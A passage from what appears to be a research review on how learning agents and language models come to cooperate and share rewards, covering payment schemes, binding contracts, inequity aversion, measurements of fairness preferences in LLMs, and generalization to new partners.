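LIO also requires a lot of information about the recipient. The basic version uses the recipient's actual policy and learning updates. A decentralised version estimates the policy from the recipient's actions, but still requires access to the recipient's observations and rewards, and knowledge that it learns by reinforcement. Competing firms would be unlikely to share this information. The method also assumes that payments change the recipient through training, which would not happen with a deployed language model whose weights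 are fixed.

LIO also leaves room for exploitation. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ordinary learner cooperated and the LIO agent defected. Suppose the payments had been real, with the usual payoffs of 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for the cooperator. A payment of just over 1 would keep the partner cooperating. The payer would get about 3, as it would under mutual cooperation, while the partner would get about 1, as it would if both defected.

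In a version of Escape Room where only one agent could pay, the lever-puller's average reward stayed below zero even after payments, so it would have done better standing still. Once the lever-puller had learned to pull the lever, the payer no longer needed to compensate it fully.

### Gifts based on influence

With LASE, a method described by Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, every gift comes out of the giver's own reward. Its size depends on how much the recipient's latest action helped the giver:

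wᵢⱼ = [Qᵢ(j's action) − average Qᵢ over j's possible actions] / [(n − 1) × (highest Qᵢ − lowest Qᵢ)]

Here wᵢⱼ is the fraction of agent i's reward that goes to agent j, and Qᵢ is i's estimate of its own future reward. The average weights each possible action by how likely i thought j was to take it. If the result is negative, the gift is zero. COMA calculates credit similarly, but uses the team's return instead of one agent's.

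Suppose there are four agents, and A expects to earn 10 after B cleans the river. A would have expected 4 if B had taken the least helpful action, and 7 on average over B's likely actions. B then receives (10 − 7) / (3 × 6), or one-sixth, of A's reward at that step.

LASE works without access to other agents' rewards or learning methods. It predicts their actions by estimating what they can see. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LASE agents each cooperated about 93% of the time. In another game, four agents could clear six snowdrifts. Each cleared drift gave every agent a reward of 6 and subtracted 4 from the reward of the agent that cleared it. The LASE agents' total reward came close to the maximum of 120.

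In Cleanup with four LASE agents, one agent did all the cleaning and picked no apples, and the others gave it more than they gave one another. Equality was 0.802 after gifts and could not have been above 0.75 before them, because one of the four agents earned nothing. Agents trained on the group's total reward earned more altogether, but two of them picked all the apples, so equality was 0.496. That figure reflects who picked the apples, with no sharing afterwards, so it isn't a fair test of a group that pools its earnings.

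Kong and colleagues also placed one LASE agent with a scripted cleaner, a scripted apple picker and an agent that moved at random. The LASE agent gave more to the cleaner than to the picker. When they placed it with three selfish learners, its gifts led one of them to start cleaning.

Nobody enforces these gifts. The formula is part of the agent's design, and an owner who cared only about the agent's own reward could remove it. The formula can also reward a bad reputation. The gift in the example would have doubled to one-third if A had expected B to take the least helpful action, and it would have been zero if A had been certain that B would clean, because the average would then have been 10. Average gifts stayed above zero in the experiments, but an agent could in principle earn more by being helpful only occasionally.

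Kong and colleagues also ran a version that treated all the recipient's actions as equally likely, which removes this problem. Agents in this version performed only slightly worse but gave away more of their rewards, 46% in Cleanup compared with 35%.

### Binding contracts

A contract commits agents to payments before they act. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), one agent proposes a rule for transferring reward at the start of a Markov game, and the others accept or reject it. If everyone accepts, the environment carries out the transfers automatically. Otherwise the agents play the original game. Agents can still take any action under the contract, but it changes the reward for each action.

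In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the contract requires a defector to pay a cooperator 1.5:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| **A defects** | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Each agent now earns 0.5 more by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 would work, because an agent would otherwise gain 1 by defecting. Both have reason to sign, since each expects 1 without the contract and 3 with it, and neither pays the other if both cooperate.

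Christoffersen and colleagues extend this to a general theorem. If its conditions hold, the agents maximise their total reward in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a set of policies that no agent could gain by abandoning alone at any point in the game. The conditions are:

- Every agent sees the full state of the game.
- Only one agent may propose contracts.
- A contract can set a transfer for every state and combination of actions.
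- Transfers can be as large as R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest possible reward per step.

The last condition allows fines as large as anything an agent could earn in the whole game. If the largest reward is 1 and γ is 0.99, the limit is 100. The proposer can therefore write a contract that fines any departure from the best joint plan so heavily that nobody departs from it. If the next state always reveals who departed, the contract doesn't need to refer to the agents' actions.

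The proof relies on agents accepting any contract that makes them better off. But when several agents must agree, each may reject a good contract because it expects another agent to reject it, and no agent can change that outcome alone. The theorem therefore needs an extra assumption to rule out this deadlock.

### Training agents to use contracts

Agents find contracts hard to learn because they can't judge an offer until they know how everyone would play under it. Christoffersen and colleagues developed a training method for this problem called MOCA. The agents spend about nine-tenths of their training playing under randomly chosen contracts, so they learn what each one is worth to them. They then learn which contracts to propose and accept, while the way they play under each contract stays fixed.

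The researchers tested MOCA with 2, 4 and 8 agents in five games. For each game, they designed a type of contract in which the agents chose one number. In Cleanup, it was a payment of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste an agent removed, with the other agents splitting the bill. In Harvest, it was a fine of up to 10 for picking an apple with few other apples nearby. In a traffic game, an ambulance lost 100 for every step of delay and the cars in front lost 1, so the ambulance could offer to pay them to let it past.

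Contracts brought groups of all three sizes to the best possible result in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Harvest, Cleanup and the traffic game, MOCA at least matched a central controller trained to maximise the total reward, and often did much better. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where there was so much space that selfish agents did best. MOCA can beat the central controller because the controller has to choose among all combinations of actions, and their number grows exponentially with the number of agents. Without MOCA's random contracts, groups of four or eight agents did worse in Cleanup. In a simple investment game, however, ordinary training with contracts beat MOCA, especially in larger groups.

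Two features made the task easier than real contracting. To help the agents explore contracts, MOCA's second stage counted the votes of only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer, so with eight agents a contract could take effect in training without the consent of the other five. The agents also couldn't breach a contract, because the environment changed the rewards itself. Separate firms would need a way to enforce the payments and someone to observe whether the river was clean.

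### The proposer can take the whole gain

The right to reject a contract protects an agent only from ending up worse off than it would be without one. Suppose A proposes that both agents cooperate and that B pays a signing fee of 2. With the standard payoffs, A gets 3 + 2 = 5 and B gets 3 − 2 = 1. B would also get 1 without a contract, so it gains nothing by refusing. If A lowers the fee slightly, B strictly prefers to sign.

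Christoffersen and colleagues show that this happens in general. In equilibrium, the total reward is as large as possible, but the proposer collects the entire increase and everyone else gets what they would have had without a contract, so the agents who do the work may gain nothing. This matters a great deal when the agents belong to separate firms, though little when they are a fleet of robots with one owner.

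Letting several agents propose contracts doesn't reliably fix the problem. In an example from Christoffersen and colleagues, the agents fail to reach the best total because one uses its own contract to strengthen its position for when the other proposes. They suggest limiting the size of transfers instead, which could make the result fairer but might rule out some useful contracts.

### Contracts between language models

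Language models can write their own terms, so they don't need a designer to reduce each contract to a single number. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four social dilemmas for points described in a prompt. Each player proposed a contract, then the players voted for one and decided whether to accept it. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 unaided and 0.80 with contracts. Repeating the game with the same partner gave 0.59. Showing the models new partners' past behavior gave at most 0.32.

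The gains from contracts were uneven. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14 when it answered without reasoning first, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.83, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. A score above 1 is more than a player gets when everyone cooperates, so Gemini did well partly at its partners' expense. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice", though its average had a wide margin of error. When they simulated a population in which users kept switching to the more successful models, the average rose to almost 1. The weaker models became rarer in that simulation, so we can infer little from it about how a weak agent would fare if it had to keep dealing with a strong one.

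Mutual consent matters even when promises are binding. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 proof by Jackson and Wilkie that binding payments do not bring about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when each player commits to them unilaterally. They also note that in their own games, players can still be in equilibrium when they reject every contract and defect, so contracts make cooperation possible but do not guarantee it.

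### Bargaining over credit

Agents can also negotiate payment based on what each contributed. In *Shapley-Coop*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to reason about their contributions while negotiating. In Escape Room, the two agents can earn 9 together and nothing alone, so the Shapley value gives each 4.5. To reach that split, the other agent must pay the lever-puller 5.5. If it could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it would pay only slightly more than 1.

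With DeepSeek-V3, ordinary negotiation only occasionally led to cooperation. When the model reasoned about how its actions would affect the other agent, the pair cooperated, but the division often favoured whichever agent reached an agreement first. Adding a second negotiation after the task, based on estimated contributions, made the division nearly equal.

For longer tasks, the method's formula for contributions gives the difference reward, not the Shapley value its name suggests, because it averages over all possible groups but uses the agent's effect on the full team every time. In Escape Room, each agent could then claim all 9 points, and the agents would have to negotiate over their overlapping claims.

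Hua and colleagues also studied a simulated software company that built a body mass index calculator. The programmer received 25% of the reward, but its contribution was 31% to 47% by a measure based on code, decisions, documents and fixes. The chief technology officer also received 25%, for a measured contribution of 5% to 12%. For most roles in the company's two projects, the reward share and measured contribution differed by less than 6 percentage points, though the measure depends on the weights chosen for each kind of work. The paper describes the rewards as "human-assigned", so it's unclear how well they test the models' bargaining.

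A payment agreed after the task also needs enforcement, because the agent that went through the door already has the 10 points and could refuse to hand over 5.5. Hua and colleagues' workflow carries out the transfer, but independent firms would have to agree on it in advance or put the money in escrow.

### Enforcement and bargaining power

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of enforcing agreements between language models. In its game, two players cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the right colour for each move. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each leftover chip earns 5. Each player starts with two green chips for the start and goal squares. One also has 14 red chips and the other 14 blue, so they often need each other's help.

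In the weakest arrangement, a player promises to pay for some of its partner's moves but can break the promise later. Contracts replace this with one of three commitments:

- **Code:** a program transfers a chip whenever the partner reaches an agreed square. A player that can't supply the chip scores zero.
- **Ordinary language:** another language model reads the whole negotiation and decides whether each move is covered.
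- **Points:** a player promises up to 20 of its final points if a particular player reaches the goal.

Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could produce better cooperative outcomes than trading alone. The models did poorly on boards where only one player needed help. For example, suppose the red player can reach the goal in six moves with its own chips and score 70, while the blue player needs one red chip and would otherwise score nothing. If red gives up the chip, it scores 65 and blue scores 75. Both are better off if blue pays red more than 5 and less than 75.

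A promise of points gives red a reason to hand over the chip, because red gets paid only if blue reaches the goal. The promise is capped at 20 points, which limits what red can demand. If blue pays the full 20, red ends up with 85 points and blue with 55. Without the cap, red could demand 74 points for the chip, and blue would still be one point better off by accepting.

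## Does building inequity aversion into agents make them cooperate?

Payments and sharing agreements change what agents receive. A designer can also change how an agent values what it receives, so that it loses utility whenever others have more or less than it does. This preference, called inequity aversion, can make agents cooperate without transfers, but the effect depends on the game and the partners. Agents with too much inequity aversion may stop collecting rewards.

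The usual formula comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed it in 1999. For N agents with payoffs r₁ to r_N, agent i's utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α / (N − 1)] Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β / (N − 1)] Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The sums run over the other agents. The first penalty, weighted by α, applies when others have more than agent i (disadvantageous inequity). The second, weighted by β, applies when they have less (advantageous inequity). Researchers call the two terms envy and guilt for short, although in a trained agent each is just a number subtracted from a reward.

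In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, agent A's utility becomes:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3 | −4α |
| **A defects** | 4 − 4β | 1 |

If B cooperates, A does better by cooperating when 3 > 4 − 4β, that is, when β > 1/4. If B defects, A still does better by defecting, however large β is. When β exceeds 1/4 for both agents, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, as in Stag Hunt.

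The threshold of 1/4 matches this game's self-interest level of 3/4. When A is ahead of B, its utility is (1 − β) times its own payoff plus β times B's, as if the two had agreed to exchange a fraction β of their rewards. When A is behind, reward exchange still gives it a reason to help a defector, but inequity aversion does not.

Envy makes cooperation riskier, because it lowers the utility of a cooperator whose partner defects. With β = 0.5 and no envy, A should cooperate if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. With α = 0.5 as well, that threshold rises to 75%.

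Envy can help agents cooperate if they can punish defectors. Suppose a cooperator can give up 0.5 of its own payoff to reduce a defector's by 2. Its payoff falls from 0 to −0.5, but the gap between them shrinks from 4 to 2.5. A selfish agent would never do this, but an agent with α above 1/3 would. The defector then gets 2, less than the 3 it would have got by cooperating.

### Comparing rewards over time

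In Cleanup and Harvest, agents pick their apples at different moments, so comparing rewards at a single step says little about who is ahead. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade:

eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ controls how quickly old rewards fade. At every step, each agent receives its game reward minus the envy and guilt penalties, which are calculated from these totals instead of from single payoffs. Each agent can also see everyone's total.

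Because the totals carry past differences forward, even a small β can have a large effect. Suppose γλ is 0.97, and an agent that is already ahead of everyone eats an apple that gives a reward of 1. Its lead grows by 1 at this step, and 0.97 of that remains at the next step, then 0.94, and so on, for a sum of about 33. With β = 0.05, the apple adds penalties of about 1.7, or 1.3 after discounting at γ = 0.99. As long as the agent stays ahead, these penalties outweigh the apple's reward. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, a β of 0.05 would change nothing. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with β = 0.05 and α = 5.

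### Guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in both games, with fining allowed, and compared them with selfish agents that used the same learning algorithm.

Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two learned to clean large amounts of waste consistently, and the group's total reward was high. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt penalty by cleaning, because cleaning produces apples for the others to eat. Envy did not help, because although an envious agent can fine a free-rider, the fine does not make cleaning any more attractive.

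In Harvest, envy worked better than guilt. Groups of five guilty agents did only slightly better than selfish ones, because who is ahead depends on the layout of the apples, which changes quickly. But a single envious agent among five could sustain the apples by fining agents that overharvested. Each fine took 1 from the agent that issued it and 50 from its target, a combined loss equal to the value of 51 apples. The agents ate many more apples than selfish agents did, but lost much of the benefit in fines.

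Hughes and colleagues explain the difference partly by what agents learn first. Suppose that in the short run cooperators earn c, defectors earn the larger amount d, and a fraction x of a large group cooperates. A guilty defector's utility is then

d − βx(d − c)

which is less than c only if x > 1/β. In this formula, β stands for the full weight of the penalties as they accumulate. If that weight is 2, at least half the group must already be cooperating before guilt can keep cooperation going. Early training in Cleanup produces several cleaners, so guilt has some cooperation to sustain. In Harvest, agents first learn to pick everything.

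### Changed motives or faster learning

Inequity aversion could work by changing which behaviour is best for an agent, or by helping the agent learn the best behaviour sooner. A selfish agent in Harvest already has a reason to leave some apples on each patch, since it too loses future apples if the patch dies. But that loss comes long after the agent picks the last apples, so it is hard for the learning algorithm to connect the two. An inequity penalty arrives as soon as the agent pulls ahead, which gives the algorithm an earlier signal against overharvesting.

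To test this, Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup and the envy penalty in Harvest. The benefit disappeared in both games. The agents were still penalized, but no longer soon after the actions that caused the penalties. This suggests that much of the original benefit came from better credit assignment over time. The test cannot rule out a role for changed motives, because a new objective has little effect if the agent cannot learn how to pursue it.

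Three small games, each with two players in separate rooms, isolated the change in motives. In one, an agent could press a button that sent all its uneaten apples to the other player. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often than selfish ones, although this could only reduce their own harvest. In another, envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer player's apples, which gained them nothing. Neither button could bring the agent a later benefit, so the agents had learned to sacrifice their own rewards or destroy someone else's.

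### How many agents need the preference

Guilt restrains only the agents that have it, and a selfish partner can exploit them. One selfish player can be enough to undo cooperation in Dawes's five-player game, where each player either keeps $8 or gives it up so that each of the others gets $3. A player who keeps the money ends up $11 ahead of everyone who gives. If all four others give, a player with a guilt weight of β = 0.8 feels guilt equivalent to losing $8.80 for keeping the money, so the player gives too. If one of the four keeps the money, the guilt drops to $6.60, and the player does better by keeping the $8.

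Hughes and colleagues accept that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable" and that such agents must make up most of the group. Envious agents can be effective in small numbers, but only where fining is possible. The designer therefore also has to get the group's mix of preferences right. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a solution at scale will probably need to combine several methods.

They also explain why they did not train every agent on the group's total reward. Such agents adapt too closely to their training partners, and in practice a designer may not have access to everyone's rewards. The argument about partners is reasonable, but the experiments did not test inequity-averse agents with new partners.

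Later studies have had mixed results with inequity aversion. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, a 2025 comparison of training methods, inequity-averse agents failed to learn effectively in a four-agent version of Cleanup. Agents trained on the group's total reward did learn, but one of them monopolised the apples while another mainly cleaned.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) tested pairs of agents in Cleanup. Inequity aversion made their rewards more equal, mainly because the free-rider left some apples for its partner rather than because the pair cleaned more. Agents that combined concern for fairness with concern for others' expected future returns learned more slowly but eventually collected significantly more.

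*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) reports the most detailed retest. In Cleanup with five agents, a strong guilt penalty stopped the agents from harvesting anything in any of the runs used to choose settings. If nobody eats, everyone is equal and nobody is penalized. In the earlier example, an apple stops being worth eating for the leading agent once β exceeds about 0.04, so the useful range of β may be narrow.

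In Harvest with seven agents, the inequity-averse group's average total was −1,935, equivalent to 38 fines in an episode with no apples. The agents either almost stopped harvesting or fined one another. Hughes and colleagues had found that one envious agent among five was enough, which suggests that a group made up entirely of them may have too many agents that fine others.

### Judging others' rewards without seeing them

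The 2018 agents could see everyone's running total of rewards, but outside a simulator an agent may be unable to tell how much another values an outcome. Mohamed and colleagues therefore let each agent learn a model of its own rewards and apply it to what it sees others do. An agent that has earned 1 for eating an apple assumes that another agent also earns 1 for eating one. During training, each agent still needs access to the others' observations and actions.

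The new method also adds to the comparison an estimate of what each agent can expect to earn from its current position. If only past rewards count, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor, even though apples will soon grow for it.

With both changes, the five agents in Cleanup split the apples and the cleaning about equally and earned an average of 270. A group whose agents valued the others' actual rewards produced about 13% more in total, but its two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. The look-ahead probably explains much of the more equal result, since it corrects the mistake of treating a cleaner as worse off than it is.

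Inequity-averse agents stopped cooperating when each could see only a 15 × 15 area around itself. Removing the look-ahead partly restored cooperation. The agents estimated current rewards as accurately as before, but they misjudged future rewards from unfamiliar parts of the map and responded to reward gaps that did not exist.

Agents could also compare contributions instead of rewards. The agents in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) lose reward mainly when their reputation falls below their peers', and to a lesser extent when they contribute much more than their peers. This suits Cleanup, where others can see how much an agent cleans, but it would be harder to apply in Harvest, where cooperating means leaving apples alone.

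### When equal payoffs are a poor target

Equal payoffs make sense as a target when agents have the same role and opportunities. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) describe an unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, in which one prisoner will serve five extra years whatever happens because of an earlier conviction. If both cooperate, they serve one and six years. The prisoner with the earlier conviction can narrow the gap from five years to two by defecting against a partner who cooperates, so inequity aversion can encourage the defection it is meant to prevent.

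The same problem appeared in Harvest with ten agents, where five earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. With ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners received such heavy penalties for falling behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples.

Demir and colleagues instead measure each agent's running total on a scale from the lowest to the highest value it has reached so far. In the prisoners' case, a similar adjustment gives both prisoners a score of 0.67 when they cooperate. In Harvest, the method led both types of agent to pick apples and made them less likely to knock each other out of play. It also lets the designer make more powerful agents more averse to inequality, and lets agents pass on what they know about others who are out of sight.

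Scoring each agent's reward against its own past range works when differences in reward are a harmless result of different roles, but it could hide differences that matter. An agent whose highest reward so far is 1 gets a perfect score when it earns 1, and so does an agent whose highest is 100 when it earns 100. The past range can't determine which inequalities to correct, so someone has to decide that.

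Agents may also value the same thing differently. When Mohamed and colleagues doubled the value of an apple for two of the five agents in Cleanup, those two still ate about as many apples as the others and earned about twice the return. None of the methods they tested, including those that used the agents' true rewards, divided the apples according to value.

In these experiments, designers set the weights on inequity aversion or searched for good ones. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether inequity aversion could evolve in a population of learning agents, and Demir and colleagues suggest that future agents could learn how strongly to apply it.

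### Measuring envy and guilt in language models

Researchers estimate α and β in language models from choices in simple games, usually played for points or money that exist only in the prompt. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum and the other has no say. A player with the Fehr–Schmidt utility keeps everything if β is below 1/2 and gives away half if β is above 1/2. An equal split therefore shows that β is at least 1/2, but not how much higher it is.

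In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who is offered a fraction s of the money, less than half, should accept only if

s > α / (1 + 2α)

In the ultimatum game, a responder with an envy weight of α = 0.8 rejects offers below about 31% of the money, so rejections are evidence of envy. Offers are harder to interpret, because a proposer may offer 40% out of guilt or fear of rejection. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates guilt from average offers in this game, so its measure may include some of that fear.

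Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, had GPT-4o play a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game, each with six sets of payoffs, and compared its choices with those of 112 people. Their model also includes a "Kantian" term, which measures how much a player cares about what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

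The table compares their estimates with the typical human range given in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* and with human values from *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025). In the second paper, 68% of the people making choices had a higher guilt weight than envy weight, although Fehr and Schmidt had expected envy to be stronger.

| | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) |
|---|---|---|
| People, typical estimates | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
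| People, *Inferring Hidden Motives* | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| People, comparison group in Lu and colleagues | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o after self-interested training | −0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o after Kantian training | −0.01 | 0.44 |

By these figures, GPT-4o's guilt weight is more than twice the level needed to cooperate with a cooperator in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, while the comparison group's falls just short. In the games, GPT-4o returned cooperation 98% of the time, compared with 31% for people. But its choices barely changed with the payoffs, and the researchers describe the weights as a summary of behaviour, not a discovery of the model's internal preferences. Despite its low envy weight, GPT-4o rejected the offer 46% of the time when a proposer kept 85 points and offered 15, compared with 19% for people.

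By contrast, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the same games, except by accepting offers in the ultimatum game. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, found that most of the models they tested favoured equal splits in dictator-style games, and estimated a stronger aversion to inequality than is typical of people. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than people did as dictators. All except DeepSeek would also accept lower offers than people would in the ultimatum game, a combination that fits strong guilt and weak envy.

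Models sometimes make generous offers for reasons other than fairness. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, found that only five of ten models offered more when the other player could reject the offer. Araujo and Uhlig, in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, identified a group of offers that appeared altruistic, but the models' reasoning showed that these offers reflected the risk of rejection. According to an earlier version of the study, some of these offers gave away more than half the money. When Gu, in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated the experiment with five consumer chatbots, all of them offered between 30% and 47%, within the usual human range.

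Models also punish unfairness between others. In a typical experiment, from *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), one player divides $30 with another, and a judge with $10 can spend some of it to wipe out the first player's earnings. Several models punished about as often as people did. *Outraged AI* (2025) found that four models punished more often than people and were less sensitive to the cost. Their punishment rate jumped when the split went from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high as the split became more unequal.

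A Fehr–Schmidt penalty would grow steadily with the gap, so the jump looks more like a rule against unequal splits. One of the four models, o3-mini, had looked almost entirely selfish when playing for its own points, so a single pair of weights is unlikely to describe how such a model behaves across situations.

### Prompting or training a preference for equality

Prompts can change these choices, but some work much better than others. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was either self-interested or morally motivated, without giving it a formula. It cooperated at high rates in both cases and still responded little to the payoffs. Cook and colleagues made models more self-interested by hiding the social context of the task and, separately, by using control vectors, which alter a model's internal activations as it runs. Assigning personas had less effect.

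Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had more success with personas. They tested three open models (Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8) in three social dilemmas and on 15 simpler choice tasks. They rated inequality aversion on a scale from −1 (seeking inequality above all else) to 1 (avoiding it above all else). Personas at the two extremes produced average estimates of −0.99 and 0.98 in the dilemmas. Moderate preferences were harder to instil, and a target of −0.5 produced an average of −0.27.

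Training can also change the weights, though not precisely. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o, each on 400 worked examples from the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma. One set showed the best choices for a selfish player, and the other for a player that weighted self-interest and the Kantian term equally. Neither set included any aversion to inequality. Guilt fell in both copies but did not disappear (see table). The self-interested copy stopped returning cooperation, yet it always cooperated when moving first, even when its stated beliefs about the other player made defection the better choice. Because this training reduced an existing tendency towards equality, it is not evidence of how well training could add one.

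### Whether stated fairness predicts action

Choices in simple fairness tests did not predict well how the three models studied by Abels and colleagues would act in social dilemmas. Without a persona, all three gave about equal weight to their own and their partner's payoffs in the fairness tests, but almost no weight to their partner's payoff in the dilemmas. They earned more for themselves than their choices in the tests would have predicted, even in the final round, when they had no future moves to plan.

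In the study by Abels and colleagues, estimated aversion to inequality was close to zero in both settings. This does not necessarily contradict the strong aversion Cook and colleagues found, because the two studies used different models and formulas. When a player is ahead, guilt and altruism predict the same choices. Abels and colleagues measured altruism separately, so they could attribute an equal split to concern for the partner, whereas under the Fehr–Schmidt formula it has to be attributed to guilt.

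When the models were given personas that specified how much to value equality, results from the simpler tasks closely tracked the inequality weights in the dilemmas. The simpler tasks were less reliable for concern about the environment and the weight on money. Behaviour in another dilemma was usually a better guide. Estimates fitted in one game and applied unchanged to another generally predicted the models' choices at least as accurately as assuming that they followed their personas perfectly. However, each game lasted at most five rounds, and the models knew the rule their partner would follow.

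## When do learned sharing habits carry over to new partners and tasks?

A habit of sharing can carry over to new partners in the same game, to new games, or from AI partners to people, but success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. An agent that cleans the river in Cleanup with any partners may still strip the patches in Harvest, where nothing needs cleaning. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation* that most methods prepare agents either for new tasks or for new teammates. They trained their agent with a varied pool of partners, and it beat earlier methods in tests that changed both the tasks and the teammates.

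Most experiments on sharing test agents with the partners they trained with, so they give only weak evidence that sharing habits carry over to new partners. Suppose two pairs of agents learn the game Cleanup separately, and each pair settles into one cleaner and one picker. Both pairs do well. But if we form a new pair by taking one agent at random from each, half the time it will have either two pickers, in which case the apples stop growing, or two cleaners, in which case nobody picks them.

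Generosity can fail in a similar way. An agent whose partners always returned its help has had no reason to learn what to do when a partner doesn't.

### Mixing trained agents with strangers

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, designed a test for the first kind of carry-over. It works as follows:

1. Train a group of agents together in a game. These are the focal agents.
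2. Separately train background agents with particular habits, and keep them away from the focal agents.
3. Mix the two groups, stop all learning, and measure the average reward of the focal agents.

In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority, which tests whether their way of cooperating still works with a few unfamiliar partners. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to adapt to the others. A third mode fills every place with copies of one focal agent, which exposes agents that depend on others to do a different job. Background agents can be demanding partners, such as one in Clean Up, Melting Pot's version of Cleanup, that cleans only if other players are cleaning.

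*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) tests how well focal agents play a game they already know with players who are new to them, an ability it calls social generalization. By that version the collection had grown to 50 games and more than 256 test scenarios, according to *marl-jax* (2023). Willis and colleagues estimated self-interest levels in Melting Pot games for agents that trained together, so their estimates don't show how much sharing works among strangers.

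Leibo and colleagues used three learning algorithms to train selfish agents, which learned from their own rewards, in 21 games. In every game that wasn't purely competitive, they also trained prosocial agents, which learned from the group's average reward.

Overall, the prosocial agents did worse than the selfish ones in the tests. In Stag Hunt, prosocial agents trained with two of the algorithms scored about as well as the selfish ones during training, but with strangers their scores fell closer to those of an agent moving at random. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors exploited them, much as selfish agents can exploit guilty ones.

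Clean Up was an exception, because only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. An agent that never learns to clean has no cooperative habit to carry over, so full sharing was useful in training despite its later risks. Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents will need to balance selfishness and prosociality according to the situation.

The verdict also depends on whose reward counts. The main score leaves out the background agents, which usually earned more when their partners were prosocial. In Chicken, prosocial visitors greatly raised the background agents' average reward but left it spread slightly less equally among them, probably because not every background agent found a cooperator to exploit. The people dealing with prosocial agents might therefore not consider these results a failure, even if the company selling the agents does.

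### Do mixed populations learn more general habits?

One way to prepare agents for strangers is to vary their partners during training. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, did this by giving agents different attitudes to other agents' rewards. They borrowed a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which expresses the balance between one's own reward and others' as an angle:

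θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

If an agent and its partners all earn 10, the angle is 45°. If the agent earns 10 and the others average 5, it is about 27°. Each agent has a target angle and loses utility when the actual angle differs from it:

U = r − w × |target angle − actual angle|

Here r is the agent's own reward and w is the weight on the preference. A target of 0° favours outcomes in which only the agent earns reward, and a target of 90° favours those in which only the others do. A target of 45° favours equal rewards, so the agent loses utility whether it earns more or less than the others.

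McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate apple patches. Each episode used five agents drawn at random from the population. In uniform populations, every agent had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°. In mixed populations, the targets varied around an average between 15° and 75°.

| Population | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
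|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

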